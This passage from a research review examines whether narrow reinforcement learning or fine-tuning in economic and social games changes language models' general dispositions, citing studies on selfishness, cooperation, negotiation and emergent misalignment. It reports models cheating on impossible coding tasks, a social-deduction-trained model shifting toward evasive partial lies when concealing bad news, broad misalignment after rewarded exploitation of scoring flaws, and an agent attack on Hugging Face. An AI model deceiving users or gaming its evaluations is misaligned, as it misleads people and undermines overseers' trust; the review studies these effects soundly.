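The last test was the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well statements describe them. It covers two sides of narcissism, wanting to be admired and looking down on others as rivals. A language model's answers are weaker evidence than its choices in the other two tests, because they show how the model describes itself, which can change even if its treatment of a partner does not.

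After training, the model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before. Jiao and colleagues conclude that narrow reinforcement learning can shift a model's social preferences beyond the task it was trained on. In their abstract, they do not name the model or report the number of training runs or any effect sizes. Without effect sizes, it is unclear whether the change was small, such as a drop in giving from 46% to 44%, or large, such as a drop to 5%.

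They mention only a comparison with the model before training. The *Coopshift* results showed that ordinary training can greatly lower cooperation without any reward for selfishness, so some of the change might have appeared in a control arm too. Playing these games may also affect a model's answers in ways that have little to do with the reward. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) measured the traits of several models before and after they played social dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher afterwards on all four antisocial traits, while gpt-oss-120b scored higher on four of six prosocial traits and did not change significantly on the other two. In a useful control arm, the model would play the same repeated game against the same opponent, for a reward that does not favor defection.

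The Dictator Game also resembles training against an opponent who keeps cooperating, because in both cases the other player does not retaliate. The model might have learned to exploit partners who cannot retaliate while remaining fair to those who can. Testing it as the proposer in the Ultimatum Game would not settle this, because a purely selfish player also makes better offers to a partner who might reject them. Stag Hunt would be more helpful, because a purely selfish player has no reason to defect against a reliable partner.

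Still, these results are hard to explain as a habit of choosing "defect", because neither the Dictator Game nor the questionnaire offers that move. The model names an amount of money in the first and describes itself in the second. If the change turns out to be large and does not appear in a control arm, the model must have learned something more general than which move to make in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

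### Teaching two preferences with the same games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of worked examples from economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They calculated the best moves for *homo economicus*, a player who cares only about its own payoff, to train one copy, and the best moves for *homo moralis*, who also gives weight to what would happen if everybody acted the same way, to train the other. The examples included the reasoning behind each move.

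In a standard form that economists use for *homo moralis*, π(x, y) is a player's payoff from choosing x when the partner chooses y, and κ is the weight on morality, from 0 to 1:

**U(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)**

The second term is what the player would get if the partner made the same choice. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, while defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ, so cooperating is better when κ is greater than one third. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is the same. *Homo economicus* has κ = 0, so it always defects in a single round.

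The main training game for examining this contrast is the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Three probabilities describe a player's strategy: how often it cooperates when moving first, after the other player has cooperated, and after the other player has defected. A selfish first mover may cooperate if it expects a cooperative reply, but a selfish second mover has no reason to. The second probability is therefore a better sign of selfishness than the first.

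The researchers then tested both copies on problems outside these games. In the Moral Machine, which asks about life-and-death choices by self-driving cars, both copies preferred to save more lives. But the self-interested copy said it would be less willing to buy such a car if its own family would be at risk, whereas the moral copy gave much the same answer regardless of who the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently favored others over itself.

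They also had the models set prices repeatedly in a two-seller market. The natural benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither seller can earn more by changing its price if the other doesn't. Prices closer to the monopoly level would earn the sellers more at their customers' expense.

| | Prompt that hints at collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Highest, near the monopoly price | Slightly above the Nash price |
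| Self-interested copy | Above the Nash price, below the original model | At the Nash price |
| Moral copy | Above the Nash price, lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

Self-interested training made the model a better seller for customers. Two sellers who both keep prices high cooperate with each other but harm their customers, so a tester has to decide whose interests count before calling a change selfish.

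The moral copy charged the lowest prices. If the formula for *homo moralis* covers only the sellers' profits, it implies higher prices than self-interest does, because two sellers who charge the same price earn most at the monopoly level. The copy may have learned a broader idea of decency from the examples, one that includes the customers, and filled in the details from pretraining. That would be a good example of a general disposition, since the narrow rule would have raised prices. But the copy could also have imitated the moral tone of the training examples and reasoned from there to a low price.

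Because both copies had the same kind of training, a difference between them is unlikely to be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. In this respect the comparison is stronger than Jiao and colleagues' comparison. It still doesn't show how far each copy moved because of its preference. Measuring that would require a copy trained on the same games with neutral content. Since the examples spelled out the reasoning, the self-interested copy may have learned to calculate its own gain whenever a prompt resembles an economics problem. Its answers about family cars are some evidence of a wider effect, but they are statements about what it would buy, and it gave up nothing by making them.

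### The same effect in the cooperative direction

If narrow training can make selfish behavior more likely, it should be able to do the same for cooperative behavior. Tennant and colleagues used moral rewards to make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. Two larger studies from 2026 tested models in situations much less like their training.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the Red-Black Game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. Team members discuss each round and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the ten rounds count three, five and ten times as much, which makes betrayal tempting late in the game.

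The researchers created training examples by having a stronger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games against nine opponent strategies. The games used five stories, including a pandemic and a climate agreement. The researchers kept only examples in which the model cooperated and justified this by the common good, regardless of what the other team had done, and removed any that argued for retaliation. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, on the remaining examples. When one trained copy joined four unmodified teammates in games with new stories, the team cooperated in 62.2% of rounds, compared with 24.8% without it.

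For a harder test, the researchers moved the trained model to Sugarscape without any further training. Sugarscape simulates 100 agents who live on a 20-by-20 grid and use up sugar and spice at every step. Half need mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they depend on trade. Agents negotiate exchanges in pairs, and each then decides whether to hand over what it promised. The researchers compared a population of trained agents with a population of unmodified ones, and gave both the same prompt, which described the agents as self-interested exploiters.

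| | Trained agents | Unmodified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Survival rate | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

Sugarscape differs greatly from a debate between teammates, and the trained agents cooperated there despite a prompt that pushed them the other way. But deciding whether to keep a promise is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents reach that decision through conversation, which they had practiced. Their training taught them to persuade as well as to cooperate. When the researchers let a trained agent in the Red-Black Game announce its vote but not give reasons, its team's cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. Better arguments could therefore explain some of the extra trades in Sugarscape, even if the agents had become no kinder.

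The trained agents may differ from unmodified agents for reasons other than the content of their training discussions, because no control group learned from equally long discussions with neutral content. The trained agents also met only copies of themselves. A test with one trained agent among 99 exploiters would show whether it keeps its promises when its partners break theirs.

Hsing and colleagues report a more direct measure of disposition. Each agent has an "identity leaning" from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism, which it updates after its encounters. Both populations started at −0.8. The trained agents moved up by 0.046 on average and the others by 0.002. The researchers interpret this as a disposition that reshapes the agents' beliefs, but 0.046 is a small change in self-description on a scale with a range of 2, even though the agents' trading changed enormously.

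Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used much better controls. They wrote realistic conversations to test and reward fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, and the other 95% was the usual training. The baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation, but received only the usual training. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently. Its average advantage was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

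In a narrower version, all of the added conversations were about health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests in other areas, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, for example, it scored 40.0% for not cheating, compared with 13.6% for the baseline. On a general test of misalignment, the difference was 3.7 points, small enough to be due to chance.

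In the most useful comparison for measuring spillover, the researchers kept the conversations and changed only the reward. They trained another model on the same conversations across all fields, but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Exposure to the conversations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement without the right reward. However, the researchers used this control only with the broad training, and not with the health-only version, which was the narrowest.

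Refusals explain at most part of the effect. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, and the baseline refused 13.2%. But when the researchers counted only cases that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

A shared disposition should also make scores on different tests rise and fall together. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between two alignment tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean that they rank the models identically. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. This suggests a general factor, but much of a model's behavior evidently depends on the particular test. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept, as part of their hypothesis, that a test of cheating in code and a test of truthfulness in medicine may both measure honesty despite looking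 quite different. None of the improvements they describe involves a model choosing between its own payoff and another player's in a game, so the results support a general shift in conduct without showing how the model would play.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had received the beneficial training and one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Both became worse on a health test, by 0.31 and 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On general questions about alignment, the first lost only 0.07 points while the second lost 0.46. This matters for the agent with ten games because it shows that a model can learn a narrow bad behavior without much of it spreading, depending on its earlier training. The researchers note that ordinary reinforcement learning might give similar protection, since the second model had had none.

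OpenAI gives a related explanation in its August 2026 report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company writes that collaboration seen outside multi-agent tasks probably generalized from multi-agent training.

### People who move from one game to another

Economists have studied the same question in people. Some differences between people persist across games. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* builds on an experiment in which people who scored as more prosocial cooperated more in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the other continue. This correlation suggests that people have dispositions, but only an experiment can show whether playing one game changes those dispositions.

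Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand ran such an experiment in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). They had volunteers play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in one of two environments. In one, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the other, the chance was 1/8 and most games ended after one round. Only the long games gave players much reason to cooperate.

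Afterwards, everyone played a set of one-shot games, including the Dictator Game. People who had played the long games were more generous, more trusting, and more likely to punish selfishness. The effect was strongest among people who tended to rely on intuition. Peysakhovich and Rand concluded that people develop rules of thumb in settings where cooperation pays and then apply them in settings where it doesn't.

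Both groups had practiced the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the experiment has something close to a control group. The later games also offered different choices. This is probably the closest human equivalent to the test Jiao and colleagues gave their model. But the volunteers played the later games in the same session, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. Expectations could also explain some of the effect, because someone who has just met many cooperative people has good reason to trust the next one. That is not a reason to give money away in the Dictator Game, though.

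Another human experiment is harder to interpret as a change in generosity. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (2012), Jenna Bednar and colleagues had people play two games at the same time, each with a different partner. How people played one game depended on what the other game was, and they were more likely to carry over a way of playing from a game in which play was predictable. Someone who gets used to taking turns with one partner may start taking turns with another without caring any more or less about either.

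## The case that agents learn habits tied to the training game

A habit like taking turns could also explain why an agent changes in games it was not trained on. On the habit view, an agent learns responses to features of the training game, such as the prompt's layout, the names of the moves or the partner's last choice. It repeats these responses in other games to the extent that those games have the same features.

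A simplified model of learning shows why the effect should fade gradually. Suppose an agent's inclination to defect in a game is a sum of weights, one for each feature the game has. Let φ(x) be a list with a 1 for every feature that game x has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. If defection earns a reward in the training game t, training raises the weight of each feature of t by some amount η. The inclination to defect in another game x then changes by:

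**change in x = η × (φ(x) · φ(t))**

The product φ(x) · φ(t) is the number of features the two games share. If t has ten features and x shares eight of them, the inclination changes 80% as much in x as in t. If they share only one, it changes 10% as much.

Real networks learn their own features and combine them in more complicated ways. But the model shows that the habit view predicts plenty of transfer between similar games, such as two payoff tables in the same prompt.

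### Five games in one format

The fine-tuning experiment by Tennant and colleagues is the most detailed test of this kind. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, for 1,000 episodes of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main experiments, its partner played tit-for-tat. Each prompt contained the payoff table and both players' previous moves. The model had to answer with only the neutral name of a move, "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The researchers compared several rewards, with five training runs for each.

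| Type of training | Reward for a permitted answer |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own points in that round |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points in that round, added together |
| Selfish and deontological | The model's own points, minus 3 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated |

The selfish model learned to defect almost every time. That is a poor long-term strategy against tit-for-tat, but each answer earned only the points from its own round, and defecting always scores higher within a single round. The training probably taught the model to give the best answer to a single prompt, regardless of its effect on later rounds.

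The researchers then tested the models in the same game and four others, against a partner that moved at random. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" but otherwise kept the wording of the prompt. The new games were Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. The model gets 3 points and its partner 2 if both choose the first move, the reverse if both choose the second, and both get nothing if they choose differently. In Defective Coordination, both players get 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and 0 if they choose differently.

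The payoffs show what a model should do against a random partner if it cares about its own points or about the pair's total.

| Game | Best for the model's own points | Best for the pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | No difference | Cooperate |
| Chicken | Defect | Cooperate |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Cooperate | No difference |
| Defective Coordination | Defect | Defect |

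Each model played much the same way in all five games. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, regardless of its partner's last move or the payoffs. In four of the games, cooperating earned the pair at least as much in total as defecting would have, but in Defective Coordination it earned less. Against a random partner in that game, always cooperating earns the pair an average of 1 point per round, while always defecting earns 4. The payoffs were in the prompt, so a model that had learned to maximize the pair's total should have switched to defecting.

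Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model became biased toward cooperation because mutual cooperation was the best outcome in its training game. The rules "increase the total" and "choose the first move" earned the same reward in training, and the model seems to have learned something closer to "choose the first move".

The deontological model almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated, in any of the games, and it mostly defected against a partner who had just defected. This looks more principled, but a model could do the same by copying the partner's last move, which is named in the prompt. Copying would satisfy the norm in every game of this format, so the model's record doesn't show that it learned anything about fairness.

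The prompts may have been even more alike than the payoffs suggest. In the printed examples for all five games, the model defected in the previous round, its partner cooperated, and the model scored 4 points and its partner 0. Those scores match the payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma but not those for the other four games. This could be an error in the printed examples, but if the actual tests contained the same sentence, the model saw a result from its training game in every test.

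### What the selfish model learned

The selfish model matters most for the question of spillover, and Tennant and colleagues tried it on more than the five games.

| Change to the prompt | Behavior of the selfish model |
|---|---|
| New names for the moves, in the same order | Much the same as in training |
| The trained names with their meanings exchanged | Kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating |
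| New names, with both the rows and the columns of the table reversed | Cooperated about as often as it had defected before |
| Payoffs described in sentences | Much the same as in training |
| Two flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no points | Closer to random, with a lean toward letting the other clean |
| A Prisoner's Dilemma mentioned by name, with no payoffs | Closer to random, with a lean toward defecting |
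| An unnamed game with no payoffs, after the partner chose "action3" | Chose "action4" more often than chance |

Swapping the names or reversing the table does not change the game. A model that had learned to maximize its own points could have used the table to keep defecting, but the selfishly trained model cooperated, so it appeared to have become very moral. The morally trained models appeared to have become less moral.

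The model did not use a simple cue. When the researchers swapped the trained action names, the model kept choosing by name. With new names it had to rely on something else, perhaps their order in the table. But reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference, so it had not just learned to choose the bottom row. When the researchers repeated the selfish training with "action1" as the defecting move, the model again defected nearly every time, so a preexisting bias toward "action2" does not explain the result.

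The most revealing case is the unnamed game, where Tennant and colleagues count "action4" as defection and suggest that selfish motivation learned in one setting can lead to selfish behavior in another. But this prompt contains no payoffs, so choosing "action4" takes nothing from anyone. Another possible explanation, which they also offer, is that the model matched the order of the new names to the order of the old ones. That would explain both this result and the reversed table, while a selfish motive explains neither.

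The flatmates scenario is better evidence for a disposition, because letting someone else do the cleaning is recognizably selfish and the prompt has no table. But this option was also called "action4". Listing it as "action3" would show whether the model favored leaving the cleaning to someone else or just the second name. The effect was also weaker here than in the tables, as we would expect if the model had learned a habit.

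Another problem is that nearly all the table prompts ask which move would earn the model the highest possible score, so a model that defects may be following the instruction. These prompts don't show how the model would treat a partner if it were free to choose.

These findings come from a small model that gave one-word answers and could not reason first, so it had little opportunity to draw on what it had learned in pretraining about selfish people. A larger model that reasons before answering might learn something more general from the same reward. After all, Jiao and colleagues found a selfish shift in the Dictator Game.

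### Larger models and moral stories

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) applied the same framework to three larger models, with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner for up to 200 episodes. One copy earned only the game's points. A second also earned a reward for moral actions, and a third earned one for moral reasoning, which another language model judged.

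The main test was a set of 30 short stories about topics such as deception, loyalty, corruption and sharing scarce resources. Each story offered four choices, which Singh's group had rated for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness. The ratings combine into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is more ethical.

| Model | Untrained | Selfish reward | Reward for moral actions | Reward for moral reasoning |
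|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

Selfish training had no consistent effect. One model's score got worse, another's improved and the third barely changed. The largest change was in the 9-billion-parameter model, whose score worsened by 0.033, the same as if one story in 30 had gone from the best possible score to the worst. The two morally trained copies of that model also scored worse than the untrained one, so the change may be a side effect of any training on the game.

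In a separate test of 200 yes-or-no moral judgments, selfish training changed no model's accuracy by more than one percentage point, but moral training lowered the largest model's accuracy from 78% to 66.5%. This drop shows that the training framework can change a model's behavior outside the game, which makes the lack of a clear effect from the selfish reward more informative.

This result is still only weak evidence against a disposition. Thirty stories are too few to detect a modest shift, and all the scores are close to the ethical end of the scale, where a model that has become somewhat greedier can still choose the obviously decent option. The result would also mean little if the selfish copies had not learned to defect reliably, and they trained for at most a fifth as many episodes as Tennant and colleagues used.

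### Negotiators trained on one kind of deal

More varied games give a better idea of how transfer depends on the similarity between games. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a four-billion-parameter model on each of six negotiation games and tested every copy on all six.

In Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. In Craigslist and Marketplace, players negotiate the price of an item. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of employment, including salary and holidays. In Calendar, an assistant arranges a meeting at a time that suits its user.

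The reward measures how well the model does for the side it represents. In the price games, the buyer's score is its share of the bargaining range:

**buyer's score = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)**

If the range runs from $60 to $100 and the buyer and seller agree on $70, the buyer scores 0.75 and the seller 0.25. The table shows the change from the untrained model's score, with training games in rows and test games in columns.

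| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | **+0.073** | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | **+0.027** | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | **+0.265** | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 |
| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | **+0.115** | +0.072 | −0.013 |
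| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | **+0.239** | −0.002 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | **+0.664** |

Training on either of the two price games raised scores on the other by far more than in any other pair of games, but it slightly lowered the average score on the remaining games. The gain probably came from a specific tactic, the low opening offer. After training, 78% of the buyer's opening offers were below its target price, compared with 3% before. This tactic helps in any haggling over price but has no obvious equivalent for two people trying to find an afternoon when both are free.

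Hua and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the structure of the games, but most of the support for this comes from the price games. Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo are also closely related, since both involve dividing goods, but training on either one raised scores on the other by only about 0.015, about as much as scores varied between repeated evaluations. Training on Deal-or-No-Deal raised scores on Calendar much more than on CaSiNo. Part of the reason may be that CaSiNo left little room for improvement, since even training on it directly added only 0.027.

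The study measures success in negotiation, not selfishness. A model can score higher because it has become greedier, or because it has learned which goods the other side doesn't want and so found a better deal for both. Greed could also lower its score, since a negotiation that runs out of time earns nothing. If training on Calendar had made the model stubborn in every game, it might have lost deals in Craigslist and Job Interview, and the result would look like a failure to transfer. Researchers would have to examine the offers and concessions to tell whether the model had become more selfish.

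### Liars, spies and villagers

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on games in which some players have a secret role. In Werewolves, for instance, two werewolves hide among four villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the winning turns of stronger models, then rewarded it for winning three such games. They tested it against a stronger model in those games and in three held-out games that also had hidden roles.

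| Stage of training | Win rate in the three training games | Win rate in the three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After fine-tuning on winning turns | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Some of what the model learned carried over, then disappeared as training continued. Its play became more formulaic, and in the held-out games it more often gave answers in an invalid form. A repeat of the main training peaked at 51.4% in the held-out games after 60 steps, then fell to 38.1% by step 180. However, all ten runs with a lighter version of the training finished above the fine-tuned model, averaging 45.8%.

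In a tournament of 17 games against nine other models, the improvement came mainly from games with hidden roles. The model's rating did not change significantly in bluffing games or in normal-form games, a class of small payoff-table games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. The habit view predicts this pattern, but the ratings depend on wins and losses, so a model could become more or less selfish without winning more often.

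The model's deception also depended on its opponent. When it played the hidden roles against its training opponent, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% during the first 180 steps of reinforcement learning. Against an opponent it had not trained against, the rate stayed at 37.5%. Its play on the majority side did carry over to the new opponent, and its win rate there rose from 40.8% to 57.2%.

One result suggests that habits learned in the training game can carry over to other settings. During training, hidden players told fewer outright lies and more often accused people they knew to be innocent, which is harder to disprove. He et al. then gave the model ordinary assistant conversations in which it had a reason to conceal bad news. Between fine-tuning and step 240, outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% of these conversations, while partial lies, such as evasions and omissions, rose from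 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

The model's preference for lies that are hard to check had carried over from a party game to conversations with no teams, votes or secret roles, though the model had not become less honest overall. A habit tied to how the games look would hardly explain that. The preference could still be a learned tactic that works wherever someone might check a claim. A win rate would not show this change, so an agent's conduct may have changed even if its success transfers poorly.

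### Distance from the training data

None of these studies measures how similar two games are for the model itself. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made this kind of measurement for language models they fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

Before the fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's internal activity for each training prompt and averaged it to find a center, c. They did the same for 822 test prompts drawn from real conversations with chatbots. If h(x) is the activity for test prompt x, its distance from the training data is:

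**distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)**

The cosine is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After the fine-tuning, another language model rated how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 100.

The more distant a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average Spearman correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance increases. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07, so the pattern was not simply due to distant prompts rarely leading to harmful answers. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the network layer with the strongest correlation for each model, but other layers showed the same pattern.

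Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found something similar with another method. They used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well it would behave afterwards on different prompts.

The format of the training data affected how often models gave misaligned answers, as one would expect if they learn habits tied to the training setting. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions was 52.5% lower on average when the training data was written as code instead of advice.

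The researchers also looked for the internal direction that distinguishes misaligned answers from good ones. In one Qwen model, the direction after training on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction after training on unpopular tastes in art and music. It had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction after training on the same medical advice presented as code. The directions were therefore more alike when the training sets shared a conversational format than when they shared the same harmful content.

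An experiment with an Olmo model also counts against the idea that every kind of harmful training strengthens a single "bad character". After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found after this training reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

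Across four models, instructions to be evil produced more harmful answers on average than fine-tuning on insecure code did, but with no consistent relation to distance. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a general evil persona. That goes a little too far, because a persona could also come out more strongly in situations that resemble the ones in which it was rewarded, much as a person's character can include being ruthless at work and generous at home.

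Distance worked as a predictor for prompts with different meanings, but it failed almost completely when the researchers reworded a prompt or added a random word fragment to the end, although such small changes could alter the answers a great deal. The researchers also used only fine-tuning on examples, whereas an agent that learns to defect usually does so through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that bad behavior will stay narrow, however. The researchers note that others have found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning that rewarded models for exploiting flaws in how their work was scored.

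Zhang and colleagues found further evidence against the habit view. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would teach it to give bad advice without causing broader misbehavior. None did to a meaningful degree. Models that learned the narrow task better usually behaved worse elsewhere. Distance from the training topic may determine where the misbehavior is worst, but ordinary training did not confine it to that topic in these experiments.

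### Where the two views still disagree

The distance result seems to favor habits, but that depends on which games the model represents as similar. A language model may represent the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Dictator Game similarly because both let a player profit at someone else's expense. In the simple model of learning above, "I can gain by hurting someone" could be one of the features in φ. If that feature outweighed the others, training would raise selfishness wherever the agent could gain by hurting someone, and the habit and disposition views would make the same prediction.

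A change from advice to code halved the effect, which suggests that the effect depends on more than social meaning. In the small model that Tennant and colleagues trained, names and positions mattered more than payoffs. Either result could differ in a larger model or in one that reasons before it acts.

The two views lead to different predictions when a move looks like the one the model was trained to choose but has the opposite social meaning. For example, selfish training in the Prisoner's Dilemma might have taught a model to choose the second move in a table.

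| Test after training | If it learned a habit | If it became more selfish |
|---|---|---|
| The same game with the table reversed | It may start to cooperate | It continues to defect |
| A similar table in which the second move costs the model points and helps nobody | It still tends to choose the second move | It avoids the second move |
| A similar table with no other player, where both moves pay the same | It favors the second move | It has no reason to favor either |
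| A conversation about sharing money, with no table or named moves | It changes little | It keeps more for itself |

The first three tests keep the appearance of the training game but remove the link between the trained move and selfishness. The last test does the reverse. A fall in generosity in that test would be evidence of a selfish disposition even if it were smaller than the change in games with tables, because such a disposition can also be stronger in familiar settings. The case for a disposition would be weaker if the change disappeared when researchers compared games equally distant from the training game, only some of which let the agent exploit a partner.

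## Whether agents without language pretraining have a disposition to shift

An agent can treat "I can gain by hurting someone" as a common feature of two games only if it has learned to recognize that feature in both. Language models may have learned to do this from text. Apart from the experiments with people, nearly all the transfer results so far come from language models, as does the evidence on emergent misalignment. An agent that has only played games has read nothing about selfish or generous people, so if selfish training in one game changed how it treats others in other games, the cause would have to be something it had learned by playing.

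### Why the agent must already play every game well

Training a new network to defect in one game and then testing it in others can't show whether the training changes its social behavior, because the network has no competent behavior in the other games to change.

Agents without language pretraining can fail after a much smaller change than a switch to a different game. In their cooking experiments, Jha and colleagues used two methods that prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, trained each agent in a single kitchen, and then tested the agents in 100 new kitchens. The agents earned nothing in any of the new kitchens, even though the rewards and controls were the same. The researchers think the agents had learned sequences of movements, such as going to the third square from the left and interacting with whatever is there, instead of the task of cooking onions and delivering soup.

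An agent that doesn't know how to play a game can also look hostile. In Gathering, an agent that picks among the eight actions at random fires its beam in 12.5% of steps, while a skilled, peaceful agent never needs to fire. Another agent may look peaceful only because it can't aim its beam.

The starting agent therefore has to be a single network that has trained on many games until it plays all of them well. In every held-out game, it should earn far more than random play, and ideally about as much as an agent that trained only on that game. It should also be capable of both the cooperative behavior and the selfish or aggressive one. In Clean Up, for example, it should know how to clean the river and how to hit another player with the beam. A tester can check this by looking for situations in which the agent does each. If it never fires the beam, even when attackers surround it, a later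 finding that it is still peaceful is only weak evidence against spillover.

The agent also has to keep this competence through the narrow training, and even cooperative training can weaken it. Jha and colleagues trained one agent for 3 billion steps on a huge variety of generated kitchens. They then made five copies and trained each for another 100 million steps in one of five standard kitchens, at a lower learning rate. With unfamiliar partners, the copies did better than the original agent in the standard kitchens but worse in 100 new ones.

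The extra training was only about 3% as long as the original training, and it rewarded the same teamwork in the same game. A copy trained to defect would probably also lose some general skill. It might then get in other players' way or leave work undone without having become more selfish.

### What could act as a disposition

In an agent that has learned only from games, a disposition could consist of a feature that many games have in common and a shared response to it. Suppose the network has an internal signal c that is 1 when another player wants the item in front of the agent and 0 when nobody else does. The agent's inclination to take the item in game x might then be:

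**inclination in game x = aₓ + b × c**

The number aₓ applies only to game x, while b applies to every game. An agent tends to grab contested items if b is positive and to leave them alone if b is negative.

Narrow training that rewards the agent for taking contested items in game t can increase this behavior by raising aₜ, which creates a habit specific to that game, or by raising b, which changes how the agent treats others in every game. If all the items in the training game are contested, the rewards don't favor raising one over the other. In this simple model, both then rise by the same amount, so the agent's behavior changes half as much in the other games as in the training game.

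The result changes if half the items are uncontested and the agent loses points for taking those. The contested items raise aₜ and the uncontested ones lower it, so it hardly changes, while b keeps rising. Nearly all of the change then carries over to other games. But this training rewards the agent specifically for depriving others, so it is closer to training spite than selfishness.

A real network may have no equivalent of b. If the ten games look very different, a large enough network can learn a separate way to play each one. A shared signal becomes more useful when each game comes in too many versions to learn separately, and when "someone else wants this" helps to predict reward in all of them. The training partners should also vary, so that the agent has to attend to what each one does.

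*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes games that could be part of such a training mix. It generates new maps and hidden rules for Clean Up and Commons Harvest, two Melting Pot substrates, varying almost everything except the conflict between private gain and the common good. In its version of Clean Up, players clean with pairs of tools, and only seven of the 16 possible pairs do anything. What each pair does changes between episodes, with 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. In its version of Commons Harvest, an apple's color and ripeness affect both its value and how fast it grows back, which allows 60,466,176 sets of rules.

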